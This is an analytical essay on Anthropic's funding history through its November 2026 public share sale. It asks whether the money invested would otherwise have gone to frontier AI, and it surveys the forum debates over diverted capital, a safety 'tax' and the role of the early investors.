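# Whether the capital invested in Anthropic would otherwise have funded frontier AI

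## Who financed Anthropic, and what the question asks

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds the Claude family of AI models and sells them mostly to businesses, which use them to write software and handle office work. Former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely.

By November 2026 investors had put close to $250 billion into Anthropic. Some of them might otherwise have funded frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the work of building them) elsewhere. They might have backed a rival such as OpenAI, or spent the money in a laboratory of their own, as Google could have done. Such money was diverted from other developers and did not make the industry larger. Other investors might have bought government bonds or an office block, so their money was new to frontier AI. The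 payments are on record, but the split between diverted and new money cannot be observed, because it depends on a counterfactual, a world in which some actual event did not happen.

### The record

Private companies usually sell shares in rounds, lettered in order, and each round sets a valuation, which is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares. Anthropic's first backers were mainly wealthy individuals. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, led the first round, according to the EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which Anthropic put at $580 million. Venture capital followed in 2023, when Spark Capital led a $450 million round (Under30CEO, *Anthropic IPO Prices Above Range in a Record Offering*). The rounds then grew quickly. Silicon Valley Daily's *Anthropic Valued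 at $61.5 Billion With $3.5 Billion in New Funding* (2025) reported one of $3.5 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced $13 billion six months later, and Anthropic (2026) announced $65 billion in May 2026. Several dates and valuations come from *Anthropic stock*, a page by Forge, a broker of private shares, that lists each class of stock from the company's incorporation papers.

Amazon and Google, which rent cloud computing capacity to Anthropic, invested in the company on separate terms. Anthropic's prospectus (the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public) shows how much each had paid and how much each had only promised. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports both figures.

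The public sale took place on 18 November 2026, at $83 a share. Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of stock at the same price in a separate private placement. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* lists the companies.

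| Date | Financing | Amount | Lead investors or buyers | Kind of investor | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Series A | $124 million paid | Jaan Tallinn | Individuals, a foundation | $0.6 billion | EA Forum, Forge |
| 2022 | Series B | $580 million paid | Sam Bankman-Fried | Cryptocurrency executives, individuals, a foundation | Not announced | Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Series C | $450 million paid | Spark Capital | Venture capital | $4.5 billion | Under30CEO |
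| 2023–2026 | Amazon's notes and shares | About $18 billion paid; up to $15 billion more pledged | Amazon | Cloud provider | Varied | Hindustan Times |
| To 2026 | Google's notes and shares | About $23 billion paid; $20 billion more pledged | Google | Cloud provider | Varied | Hindustan Times |
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion paid | Lightspeed | Venture capital, asset managers, companies | $61.5 billion | Silicon Valley Daily |
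| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion paid | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | Venture capital, asset managers, sovereign and pension funds | $183 billion | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion paid | Investors included GIC, Coatue, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia | Venture, hedge and sovereign funds, suppliers | $380 billion | Forge |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion, including $15 billion of earlier cloud-provider pledges | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | Venture, hedge and sovereign funds, chipmakers, cloud providers | $965 billion | Anthropic |
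| November 2026 | Public share sale | $79.4 billion to Anthropic; $2 billion to its founders | Public shareholders | Funds and individuals | About $1.5 trillion | NPR, Head Topics |
| November 2026 | Private placement | $26 billion agreed | AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC | Chipmakers, cloud providers | As above | Head Topics |

The table has no row for Series D because Forge's entries for that round, from October 2023 and March 2024, list mainly Google and Amazon as buyers, and those companies' investments already appear in their own rows.

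### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the amounts in the table would give too large a total because some money appears in more than one row. The clearest case is Series H. Its $65 billion includes $15 billion that cloud providers had already promised, which is also counted in their own rows. Amazon provided $5 billion of this. The funding tracker Komo, a weak source, attributes the other $10 billion to Google.

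Amazon's investment needs similar care because summaries of the same prospectus disagree about it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports $13 billion invested and an option on $20 billion more, while Hindustan Times reports $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion to come. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, and the $5 billion difference matches Amazon's payment in Series H. Amazon's quarterly reports support the $18 billion figure. They record $8.0 billion of loans to Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, which Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites from the filing, and $10 billion of share purchases in the second quarter of 2026, which Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* covers. Amazon has promised to release the remaining $15 billion in portions of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so some of it may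 never be paid.

For Google, the overlap is between the last row of the table and the pledge further up. A March 2026 agreement let Google buy up to $10 billion of stock in the private placement, and NDTV Profit reports that such a purchase would reduce Google's $20 billion pledge by up to the same amount. Google did join the placement, so some of that $26 billion was already part of its pledge.

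Investment can finance a model directly only if Anthropic receives the money. In a primary sale, the company issues new shares and receives the buyer's cash, while in a secondary sale, an existing holder sells shares and keeps the proceeds. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that in the November sale Anthropic issued 956,351,354 shares and existing holders sold 23,648,646. The holders' total is exactly seven times the 3,378,378 shares that each of the seven founders planned to sell, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The holders' shares sold for almost $2 billion, but Anthropic received none of it to spend on chips. Nor did it receive the proceeds when FTX's bankruptcy estate resold its stake. The sums that follow therefore count only primary sales.

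Convertible notes are harder to account for. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price below what new investors pay. The company receives the cash when the lender makes the loan, not when the note is exchanged. Forge's list probably includes such exchanges. It shows Amazon's shares in November 2024 at $53.28 and $50.48, which is 5 and 10 per cent below the $56.09 that Series E investors paid the following March. In May 2026 it shows some $5.5 billion of Series H stock at $50.48 and $20.93, while everyone else in the round paid $589.01. A company is unlikely to sell new shares at less than a tenth of the going price, so these shares most likely came from old notes, for which Anthropic had already received the cash. If so, new money in Series H from outside the cloud providers was between about $44.5 billion and $50 billion, depending on whether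 the $15 billion of earlier pledges includes the $5.5 billion. This is an inference from prices; Anthropic's announcement does not mention notes.

Notes also produce large reported losses that involve no cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion reflected the rising value of its notes and similar instruments. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the lenders' right to its shares. On the investor's side, Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a gain of about $12.3 billion in a single quarter on Amazon's preferred stock. That gain came from a change in price and was not money Amazon could have spent on something else, so it does not belong in a count of capital.

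Besides investment, Anthropic gets money from customers and lenders. Customers paid it $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, when it spent $8.95 billion on compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and related infrastructure. It has a $15 billion credit line from banks and can draw up to $77 billion in further notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, which presumably includes the Amazon and Google pledges in the table. Separate companies have also borrowed to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with $35 billion borrowed in the first such deal and $63 billion in another. Lenders take different risks from shareholders and would have had different uses for their money.

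Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to the prospectus figure reported in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Outside estimates are lower. Forge lists $118.15 billion, and Rolfes (2026) used $126.8 billion in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook. Amazon and Google provided about $41 billion of the prospectus total, and everyone else provided roughly $100 billion. The announced rounds add up to a similar amount, just under $98 billion, when the $15 billion of cloud pledges is excluded. The November sale and placement added about $105 billion before fees, bringing the total to nearly $246 billion.

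More than two-fifths of the capital therefore arrived in a single week. The first two rounds, in 2021 and 2022, supplied only about 0.3 per cent, but without them there might have been no company for later investors to fund.

### Two different alternatives

"What if this investor had not funded Anthropic?" can mean two things. In the no-Anthropic case, the company never existed. In the investor-declines case, Anthropic exists and one investor turns it down, but all the others can still invest. Arguments about the company's effect on the industry usually depend on the no-Anthropic case, while someone deciding whether to invest needs to consider the investor-declines case.

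The two can give opposite answers for the same dollar. Take an imaginary pension fund that bought $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026 and would have bought property if Anthropic had not existed. Anthropic's existence then added $1 billion to the funding of frontier AI. Now suppose Anthropic exists and only the fund's decision changes, so that it doesn't buy the shares. NPR reports that orders exceeded the shares on offer, so another buyer takes the fund's place at much the same price and Anthropic raises the same amount. If that buyer would also have bought property otherwise, the fund's decision made no difference to the funding of frontier AI.

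When an investor has its own laboratory, its investment in Anthropic can reduce the total capital going to frontier AI. Suppose Google would otherwise have spent a given dollar on Gemini, its own family of models. In the no-Anthropic case, Google spends the dollar on Gemini, and the industry's total is the same as if Google had invested it in Anthropic. In the investor-declines case, Google also spends the dollar on Gemini, but Anthropic raises a replacement dollar from, say, a sovereign fund that would otherwise have held bonds. Frontier AI then receives two dollars instead of one, so on these assumptions Google's investment made the industry's total smaller.

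Replacing an investor in this way was easy in November 2026 but may have been hard in 2021, when few people wanted to finance a new laboratory with no product. How much the two cases differ therefore depends on the year as well as the investor.

### The accounting

Take the no-Anthropic case and divide each invested dollar by where it would have gone. Let *r* be the share that would have reached rival developers, *h* the share that the investor would have spent on frontier models in-house, and *o* the share that would have gone outside frontier AI. Every dollar goes somewhere, so

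*r* + *h* + *o* = 1.

The diverted part is *r* + *h* and the new part is *o*. A dollar belongs in *r* only if a rival would have received it. A dollar spent buying OpenAI shares from an OpenAI employee would not count, because the employee would receive it. The founders' share sales are excluded from Anthropic's total for the same reason.

Now suppose that an investor *i* puts in an amount *A*ᵢ. Anthropic gains *A*ᵢ, while rivals and the investor's own laboratory go without (*r*ᵢ + *h*ᵢ)*A*ᵢ. The difference is *o*ᵢ*A*ᵢ. Summed over all investors, the change in total frontier spending is

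Δ*F* = Σ *A*ᵢ*o*ᵢ + *I*,

where *I* is induced spending, the change in what other companies spend on frontier AI because Anthropic exists. It leaves out the diverted dollars, which the first term has already taken into account. *I* is positive if rivals raise their budgets to keep up with Anthropic, and negative if they cut them because it has taken their customers.

An example shows how the parts fit together. All its numbers are invented, and none is an estimate for a real investor.

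| Invented investor | Amount | *r* | *h* | *o* | Diverted money | New money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | $40 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $24 billion | $16 billion |
| Venture funds | $50 billion | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Public shareholders | $10 billion | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | | | $50 billion | $50 billion |

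If the imaginary company induces no change in rivals' spending, its $100 billion raises the industry's total by $50 billion. The increase would be $65 billion if its presence led rivals to spend another $15 billion, and $35 billion if they spent $15 billion less. A single investor's plans can also change the result. If the cloud provider would otherwise have put nine-tenths of its money into its own models, with *r* still at 0.1, its *o* would fall to zero and new money would drop from $50 billion to $34 billion.

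The formula covers only invested capital, so anything Anthropic spends from revenue or borrowing has to be counted separately. It also assumes that Anthropic eventually spends what it raises on frontier AI. Most of that spending still lay ahead at the end of June 2026, when the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93 per cent of everything it had raised. A rival might have spent the same money sooner, so diverting it to Anthropic can reduce the industry's spending in a single year even where the formula gives a net effect of zero.

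The amounts *A*ᵢ are documented, apart from the overlaps and the uncertain notes, but the values of *r*, *h* and *o* are not. For some investors there are statements of intent, which are less reliable when they come from someone with a deal to defend. For most, the only evidence is what they or similar investors did with comparable money when Anthropic was not seeking it.

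## Three answers and the arguments for them

Between 2023 and 2025, people argued about this question mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites whose readers worry more than most people about dangerous AI. The comments are short and often pseudonymous, and some of the writers worked for Anthropic or had invested in it. Few could see an investor's budget, so they reasoned from incentives. Some concluded that the money would have reached other developers anyway, some that much of it would have stayed out of frontier AI, and others that Anthropic made little difference.

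Amazon set off the first long exchange on 25 September 2023, when it announced an investment of up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In return, Anthropic agreed to move most of its software to Amazon's data centres and to train its models on Amazon's chips. Fortune (2023) presented the deal as part of Amazon's effort to become a major player in generative AI. Confino (2023) pointed out in *What is Anthropic?* that Google had already invested $300 million.

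### Diverted money and the "tax"

The news alarmed some readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that Amazon would keep pushing for more while giving less and less attention to safety. Another commenter thought this reader had overlooked what Amazon would have done without Anthropic. Amazon wanted a place in AI and had billions to spend, the commenter argued, so it would have funded a company indifferent to alignment, which is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic spends part of what it raises on alignment, so on this view it taxes other people's interest in AI to pay for safety work. The commenter put the tax rate at 50 per cent and called that a rough order of magnitude.

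The formula in the previous section cannot express this argument, because it counts everything Anthropic spends as frontier AI. Suppose instead that Anthropic spends a share *t* of each invested dollar on safety research and the rest on capabilities, meaning the work of making models more powerful. Suppose also that any other developer would have spent the whole dollar on capabilities. With *o* still standing for the share of new money, capabilities spending changes, per dollar invested, by

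(1 − *t*) − (1 − *o*) = *o* − *t*.

It falls only if the tax rate is higher than the share of new money. The table applies this to Amazon's $4 billion. The 50 per cent rate comes from the commenter, but the 10 per cent rate and all the values of *o* are invented for comparison.

| Tax rate *t* | Share of new money *o* | Change in capabilities spending | Change in safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
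| 50% | 0 | −$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | +$2.0 billion |
| 50% | 1 | +$2.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| 10% | 0 | −$0.4 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| 10% | 0.5 | +$1.6 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| 10% | 1 | +$3.6 billion | +$0.4 billion |

The argument holds at a 50 per cent rate even if a large part of Amazon's money was new, but at 10 per cent it holds only if almost all of the money was diverted. The rate therefore matters as much as the counterfactual, and nobody in the thread supplied evidence for it. It would also be hard to measure. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that its capabilities work produces the models its alignment researchers study, so an accountant could count the same training run as either capabilities or alignment spending.

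The comparison also makes Anthropic look better than it should if other developers would have spent something on safety. Remmelt Ellen, who published a long critique of Anthropic's founders in 2025, argued that customers and regulators would have pushed whichever company reached the market first to do much of the same safety training. If the alternative company spent one dollar in ten on safety, the $2 billion fall in the table's first row would shrink to $1.6 billion.

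The writer who made the tax argument did not apply it to every investor. If altruists alone had financed Anthropic, the writer said, the right comparison would be with the best charitable use of the same money, and the company would look worse, "potentially far worse". Such a tax works only on people who would not have paid for safety voluntarily. That excludes the safety-minded individuals who dominated the earliest financing, although their sums were tiny beside Amazon's. Anthropic may also fund safety in another way, according to a later LessWrong post. Its writer expected hundreds of billions of dollars to reach the field and doubted that this would have happened with only OpenAI and Google at the frontier. That money would presumably come from Anthropic shareholders, years after the capabilities spending that made their shares valuable.

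The argument that Anthropic diverts money from other AI developers came up again on LessWrong in March 2024, after the company released Claude 3. Readers were arguing about a document leaked the year before, in which Anthropic had told prospective investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Several people had understood from the company that it did not intend to advance the frontier. One commenter defended the aggressive pitch as a way to divert money from more dangerous organisations.

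When questioned, the same commenter agreed that most of the money would not have gone to OpenAI, and guessed where each kind of investor would have put it. Venture capital would probably have gone to an AI start-up that did not care about safety, while Google and other large technology companies would have spent the money on their internal efforts. If so, in the notation of the previous section, *r* is high for venture funds and *h* is high for Google. The commenter called these guesses speculation and said that information about how Google allocates its resources could change their mind.

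For venture money, much depends on what "some other AI start-up" means. Most AI start-ups do not train frontier models; they build products on models they rent from other companies. A dollar invested in one of those start-ups belongs mainly in *o*, even though an investor would call it an AI investment. The commenter partly granted this, accepting that the typical alternative start-up might advance capabilities less than Anthropic does. So even if a fund would certainly have invested in AI anyway, its investment in Anthropic can still be new money for frontier AI.

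The same commenter also asked others to predict how much less Anthropic would raise if its models came out some months behind OpenAI's. This raises a problem for the tax argument. Investors looking for a winner will not fund a company that has fallen well behind, so Anthropic can divert their money only by staying close to the front, where its models put the most pressure on rivals. If every dollar of Amazon's $4 billion is diverted and the tax is 50 per cent, the investment takes $2 billion away from capabilities. But if rivals reacted to a stronger Anthropic by spending more than $2 billion extra on capabilities, total capabilities spending would rise.

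### New money, because no one else could have taken it

In the 2023 thread, one commenter replied to the tax argument that, without Anthropic's founders, Amazon would most likely have had no outside company to invest in. The founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's success in scaling up its GPT models, the series behind ChatGPT, and few other people had done anything similar. Without them, the commenter thought, there would most likely have been no independent company remotely competitive with OpenAI.

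The terms of the deal partly support this. Besides a financial stake, Amazon wanted a developer that would fill its data centres and demonstrate its chips by training large models on them. OpenAI's main backer was Microsoft, Amazon's competitor in cloud computing. A small start-up could have taken Amazon's money but would have had trouble using the chips at a similar scale.

Another participant asked what would have stopped a new company from hiring people away from the leading laboratories. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, started the company in 2021 and had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, so an experienced team needed only about a year. If enough such people were willing to move, someone could just barely have assembled a substitute between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Amazon's announcement ten months later. But no amount of money would have produced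 a second team that quickly if the seven founders and their early colleagues were a large part of the people who knew how to do the work.

Without Anthropic, however, its founders could still have worked elsewhere. They might have joined Google or stayed at OpenAI, which would then have been stronger and perhaps able to raise more. The reply leaves out the work that Anthropic's people would have done for other employers. Investors who follow talent would have put their money into those companies instead.

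A second gap is that Amazon could have spent the money on models of its own, so showing that it had no outside company to invest in brings *r* close to zero but does not bring *o* close to one. Others in the thread expected Amazon to do this. One thought it almost certain that Amazon and Apple would enter the race, by buying a company or by hiring and reorganising their own teams. Another preferred the Anthropic deal because Amazon might otherwise have poached researchers to create a competitor with less concern for risk, but wondered how likely Amazon was to succeed, given that it was not at the frontier. Amazon's chance of success does not affect the accounting, because money wasted on a mediocre frontier model would still have been spent on frontier AI.

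Some people in the thread also blamed Anthropic for money that other companies raised. One participant named two companies Amazon might have invested in instead, Inflection (founded in 2022) and Elon Musk's xAI (founded in 2023), but suggested that both got started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. If that is right, the investments in those two companies are induced spending and belong in *I*. Another participant thought ChatGPT would have led to both companies anyway. The first accepted that this was possible but doubted that they would have raised so much money so quickly. The founding dates do not settle the matter. Both companies were founded after Anthropic, and Inflection was founded before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain Inflection's founding, though it could still explain most of the money Inflection later raised.

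The part of Ellen's essay most relevant to funding is its history of the years before Anthropic, which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Hao reported that in April 2019 Microsoft was still hesitating over its first investment in OpenAI because Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's work on video games and robotics. Researchers, some of whom wanted to win Gates over, showed him an enlarged version of GPT-2, an early language model, and Microsoft went on to invest $1 billion. Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, had co-led the team that built the model. Hao also reported that leaders at Google and Meta turned down their own researchers' requests for more resources after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out.

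On this evidence, investors committed billions of dollars after a team had shown them what it could do, rather than holding the money ready for any laboratory that asked. A team with a convincing demonstration therefore created part of its own funding, which is the best support available for the new-money answer. But the demonstrations in Hao's history were OpenAI's, and the last of them, ChatGPT, had changed investors' minds almost a year before Amazon's deal. The history makes it more likely that money reaching Anthropic in 2021 or 2022 was new, but less likely that Amazon would have stayed out of frontier AI altogether after 2022.

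Anthropic's critics could avoid this conclusion if the company had hastened ChatGPT's release. A LessWrong commenter guessed, with only about 30 per cent confidence, that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do and that someone there pressed for ChatGPT as a result. If so, part of the boom that followed would count as spending that Anthropic induced, and that sum might exceed the company's own capital. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to release a chatbot.

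Ellen also saw a pattern in the founding of the leading laboratories. DeepMind raised early money from people concerned about AI's dangers, then sold itself to Google. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind under Google and later took Microsoft's money. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI under Microsoft and took Amazon's. Each break-up led another very rich company to fund an independent-minded laboratory. Ellen presented this as a story of broken promises, but it also suggests that splitting a laboratory can enlarge the pool of capital. The pattern does not establish what Amazon would have done without a laboratory to sponsor, and Google's later investments in Anthropic fit the pattern poorly because Google already had DeepMind.

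### Little difference, because Anthropic was a "middleman"

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter defended Anthropic by describing AI companies as middlemen between investors willing to pay for AI research and researchers willing to do it for pay. Anthropic brought some of them together, but the commenter argued that without it they would have met through OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta or another laboratory. The commenter also argued that a laboratory could not reduce the total money going into AI by holding back, because investors and customers would leave one that stopped working on capabilities. It could only decide how much of the money to handle and how much of that to redirect to safety.

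As a claim about money, this extends the tax argument to researchers. It answers the objection that no rival would have been good enough to attract Amazon, because the people who made Anthropic good would have been working for the rival. But it assumes that the other laboratories could have accepted both the people and the money. Two of the three laboratories the commenter named belonged to listed companies, whose shares outsiders normally buy from other shareholders rather than from the company. In 2021 or 2022, a fund that wanted its money to reach a laboratory would have had to choose OpenAI or a newcomer. Whether the money could have reached frontier AI without Anthropic therefore depends on how much OpenAI wanted to raise and how many newcomers there would have been.

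The commenter also had an argument for the case in which Anthropic did add to the total. They imagined one world where the industry spends $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on alignment, and another where it spends $210 billion and $1 billion. They wrote that humanity would be very unlikely to survive the first world and perish in the second. The second world has 5 per cent more capabilities spending and ten times the alignment spending. Only $0.9 billion of the extra $10.9 billion, or about 8 per cent, goes to alignment, which is far below the 50 per cent tax proposed in 2023. Better data on investors would not resolve the disagreement, because the opponent in that exchange did not dispute the flow of money. They held that alignment is so much harder than building a dangerous AI that even a small acceleration does more harm than the extra research does good.

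In a LessWrong dispute in March 2024, a critic of Anthropic gave a different argument that its fundraising made little difference. The critic objected to the phrase "diverting money" and doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI or others to raise capital. The doubt is reasonable, at least for OpenAI, which went on to raise very large sums. But filling a round is weak evidence that competition had no effect, because competition for investors can also force a company to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount. Determining whether Anthropic cost OpenAI anything would require knowing what valuation OpenAI could have obtained without it.

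The middleman argument and the doubt about OpenAI contradict each other, though people sometimes cite them together as reasons to think that Anthropic's fundraising hardly mattered. Setting induced spending aside, Anthropic cannot have left both the industry's total and its rivals' budgets unchanged. If investors would have spent the same total without Anthropic, other developers had less because of the money it raised, and if no other developer had less, all of that money was new to frontier AI. The commenter who predicted that venture money would have gone to other start-ups avoided the contradiction by identifying the losers as small companies that might never have existed, whose missing funds would not show in OpenAI's results.

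### Which alternative the writers had in mind

Several of these disagreements come from people answering different questions. In the clearest case, from the 2023 thread, the participant who thought xAI and Inflection would have started anyway added that they had been imagining a world in which Anthropic turned down Amazon's partnership, while the person they were answering had been discussing a world without Anthropic. The table shows what each writer assumed and what they were trying to judge.

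| Position | Alternative world | Where the money goes there | What the writer was judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic taxes AI investment (2023) | No Anthropic | A company indifferent to alignment | How much pays for safety |
| Amazon had no outside target (2023) | No Anthropic | Not to an outside rival; in-house spending left open | Whether a comparable company would exist |
| xAI and Inflection would have started anyway (2023) | Anthropic refuses Amazon | Possibly to one of them | What options Amazon had |
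| Venture money goes to start-ups, Google's to its own models (2024) | Anthropic does not get the money | Depends on the investor | Whether diversion does good |
| OpenAI found money no harder to raise (2024) | Anthropic does not get the money | Mostly not to OpenAI | OpenAI's ability to raise funds |
| Anthropic is a middleman (2025) | No Anthropic | The same researchers, through other laboratories | Total spending and its use |

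A refusal by Anthropic has the same financial effect as the investor-declines case. Suppose the reply about outside targets is correct, and Amazon would have spent its $4 billion on warehouses if Anthropic didn't exist. Anthropic's existence then added $4 billion to frontier AI. Now suppose Anthropic exists, along with xAI and Inflection, but refuses Amazon's money. Amazon has by now decided that it needs a partner, so it invests the $4 billion in Inflection, and Anthropic raises another $4 billion from funds that would otherwise have bought bonds. Frontier AI receives $8 billion, compared with $4 billion if Anthropic had accepted. In this invented example, someone who thinks Anthropic's founding enlarged the AI race and someone who welcomes the Amazon deal could both be right, because the founding added capital to the industry and refusing the deal would have added more.

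What an individual investor can claim also depends on which alternative is considered. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, has said that the founders would have raised the money from venture capitalists without him. Even if he is right, that settles only what would have happened if he had declined to invest his own money.

### The facts in dispute

Once two people agree on the alternative world, their remaining disagreement is largely factual. They need to know what else each investor could have done with the money at the time. Amazon's options in September 2023 included its own laboratory and a few young companies. A sovereign fund's options in 2026 also included government bonds. Good evidence would be a rejected proposal, a competing bid, or a similar investment made shortly before or after. An investor's general enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence, because an enthusiastic investor might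 have bought shares in an electricity company instead.

People who say that Google's money would have gone to Gemini are also assuming that Google's AI budget is fixed. If Google caps its total AI spending, a billion dollars for Anthropic leaves a billion less for its own researchers. If it instead funds every project that looks profitable, borrowing or cutting share buybacks to do so, Gemini loses nothing and *h* is zero. Venture funds are closer to the first case, since each has a fixed sum from its backers, although a manager who finds enough promising companies can raise another fund. The defender of diversion in 2024 was right to ask how Google allocates resources, because the answer could change the estimate of diverted money by billions of dollars.

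Rivals' responses are harder to observe. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, noted that OpenAI had yet to assign its future chips and researchers and could move people to capabilities from business products or from Sora, its video generator. He thought Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to force drastic changes, but that a much stronger model might. On this account, how much spending Anthropic induces depends on how good its models are at the time. It may also depend on who is deciding. In the quarrel over the leaked pitch, one commenter imagined two developers staying so far ahead that nobody else thinks it worth spending $10 billion to catch up. In that market, a strong Anthropic would discourage newcomers while spurring on OpenAI. bhauth (2024), in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, expected evenly matched competitors to split investors' money and reduce the total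 invested.

Knowing how much Anthropic's capital added to spending on AI would not settle how much it added to computing power. Ellen argued that demand for hardware increases the supply, as when Microsoft built additional data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, expanded production. But expansion takes time. If factories can make only a fixed number of chips this year and developers together spend 10 per cent more on them, the price rises by 10 per cent and developers get no more computing power in total. In that year, Anthropic's capital could add to spending without adding to compute, so both those who call it new money and those who think it made little difference would be partly right.

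## The first investors and FTX, 2021–2022

Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, of which $500 million came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Where the early money would otherwise have gone therefore depends mostly on what FTX would have done with it. The other $204 million came from a few rich individuals and a foundation, several of whom also gave money to reduce the dangers of AI.

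According to the EA Forum, the investors in the Series A of May 2021 included Tallinn, James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Tallinn, McClave and the Center invested again in Series B. The other investors that Anthropic named in that round were Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Ellison ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried owned along with FTX, and Singh was FTX's head of engineering. Investors from outside the two companies could have supplied at most $80 million of the round's $580 million.

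SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (29 April 2022) reports that Anthropic had 40 employees and planned to use the money to build computing infrastructure for large models. The round came to $14.5 million per employee, far more than the company needed for salaries. So the early money paid for frontier AI, although Anthropic had nothing to sell yet.

### What the safety-minded investors otherwise funded

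Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He invested in DeepMind years before Google bought it. His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says those figures leave out about half of his philanthropy. He says a lack of ready cash limits his grants, because cryptocurrency prices swing and shares in private companies are hard to sell.

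If Tallinn had not invested in Anthropic in 2021, he would probably have put the money into another start-up, because his policy treats investments as the source of later grants, though he could have given it to a safety group that year. He had previously invested in DeepMind, so the start-up might have been another frontier developer, in which case Anthropic received money that would have funded frontier AI anyway. But there were very few such companies for an individual to invest in that spring.

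Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had also funded OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that he and his wife Cari Tuna fund, awarded it $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, but by 2021 it had a commercial arm and Microsoft's backing, so the grant is a poor guide to what Moskovitz would otherwise have done with the money he put into Anthropic. According to Remmelt Ellen's essay, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, advised him to invest in Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. If Moskovitz invested because he personally trusted the team, he would have been less likely to put the money into a different one.

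Moskovitz is less likely than Tallinn to have otherwise spent the money on safety grants. He had billions that he intended to give away eventually, and Open Philanthropy's grants depended more on finding projects it liked than on available cash. His other investments are a better clue to what he would have done with the money. In September 2022 he bought $350 million of new shares in Asana, the office-software company he ran.

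The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Polaris Ventures, committed $15 million in 2021 to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Foundations usually invest their endowments and make grants from the returns, so if the center bought its Anthropic shares with endowment money, the shares replaced other investments rather than grants.

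Schmidt is the individual investor whose money could most plausibly have gone to a rival. He also invested in Inflection and helped lead its $1.3 billion round in 2023. Since he backed both, his investment in Anthropic evidently did not use up the money he was willing to risk on AI developers. Without Anthropic, he might have invested more in Inflection, or he might have held one such stake instead of two.

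People this rich might also have left their money where it was, usually in shares, bonds or cryptocurrency. That still counts as outside frontier AI, since holding Microsoft shares, for example, gives Microsoft no cash to train models with. This makes *o*, the share of new money, high for nearly everyone in the first round. None of these investors has publicly described a rejected alternative that would settle the question.

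### Tallinn's defence and Wei Dai's refusal

Critics often ask Tallinn why someone who fears AI invests in it. He replied in 2025 that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would most likely have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded several other companies that came out of OpenAI. He added that the amount he gives away depends on how rich he is, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly.

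If the first claim is right, Tallinn's investment changed who owned the shares but not how much Anthropic could spend. Without it, a venture fund's backers would have received the profits that he can now give to safety work. AI shares also gain most when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks grants matter most. But the shares may be hard to sell in time, and Tallinn concedes that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon. He received nothing from the public sale, because only the founders sold existing shares in it.

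Ellen suggested to Tallinn that Anthropic would have had a harder start without him and Moskovitz. Tallinn firmly disagreed, writing that the founders would have raised as much anyway, perhaps at a better valuation. He believed they had chosen investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' profit motive to shape their early strategy. He thought the names of safety-minded backers might have helped recruit the first staff, but he was unsure.

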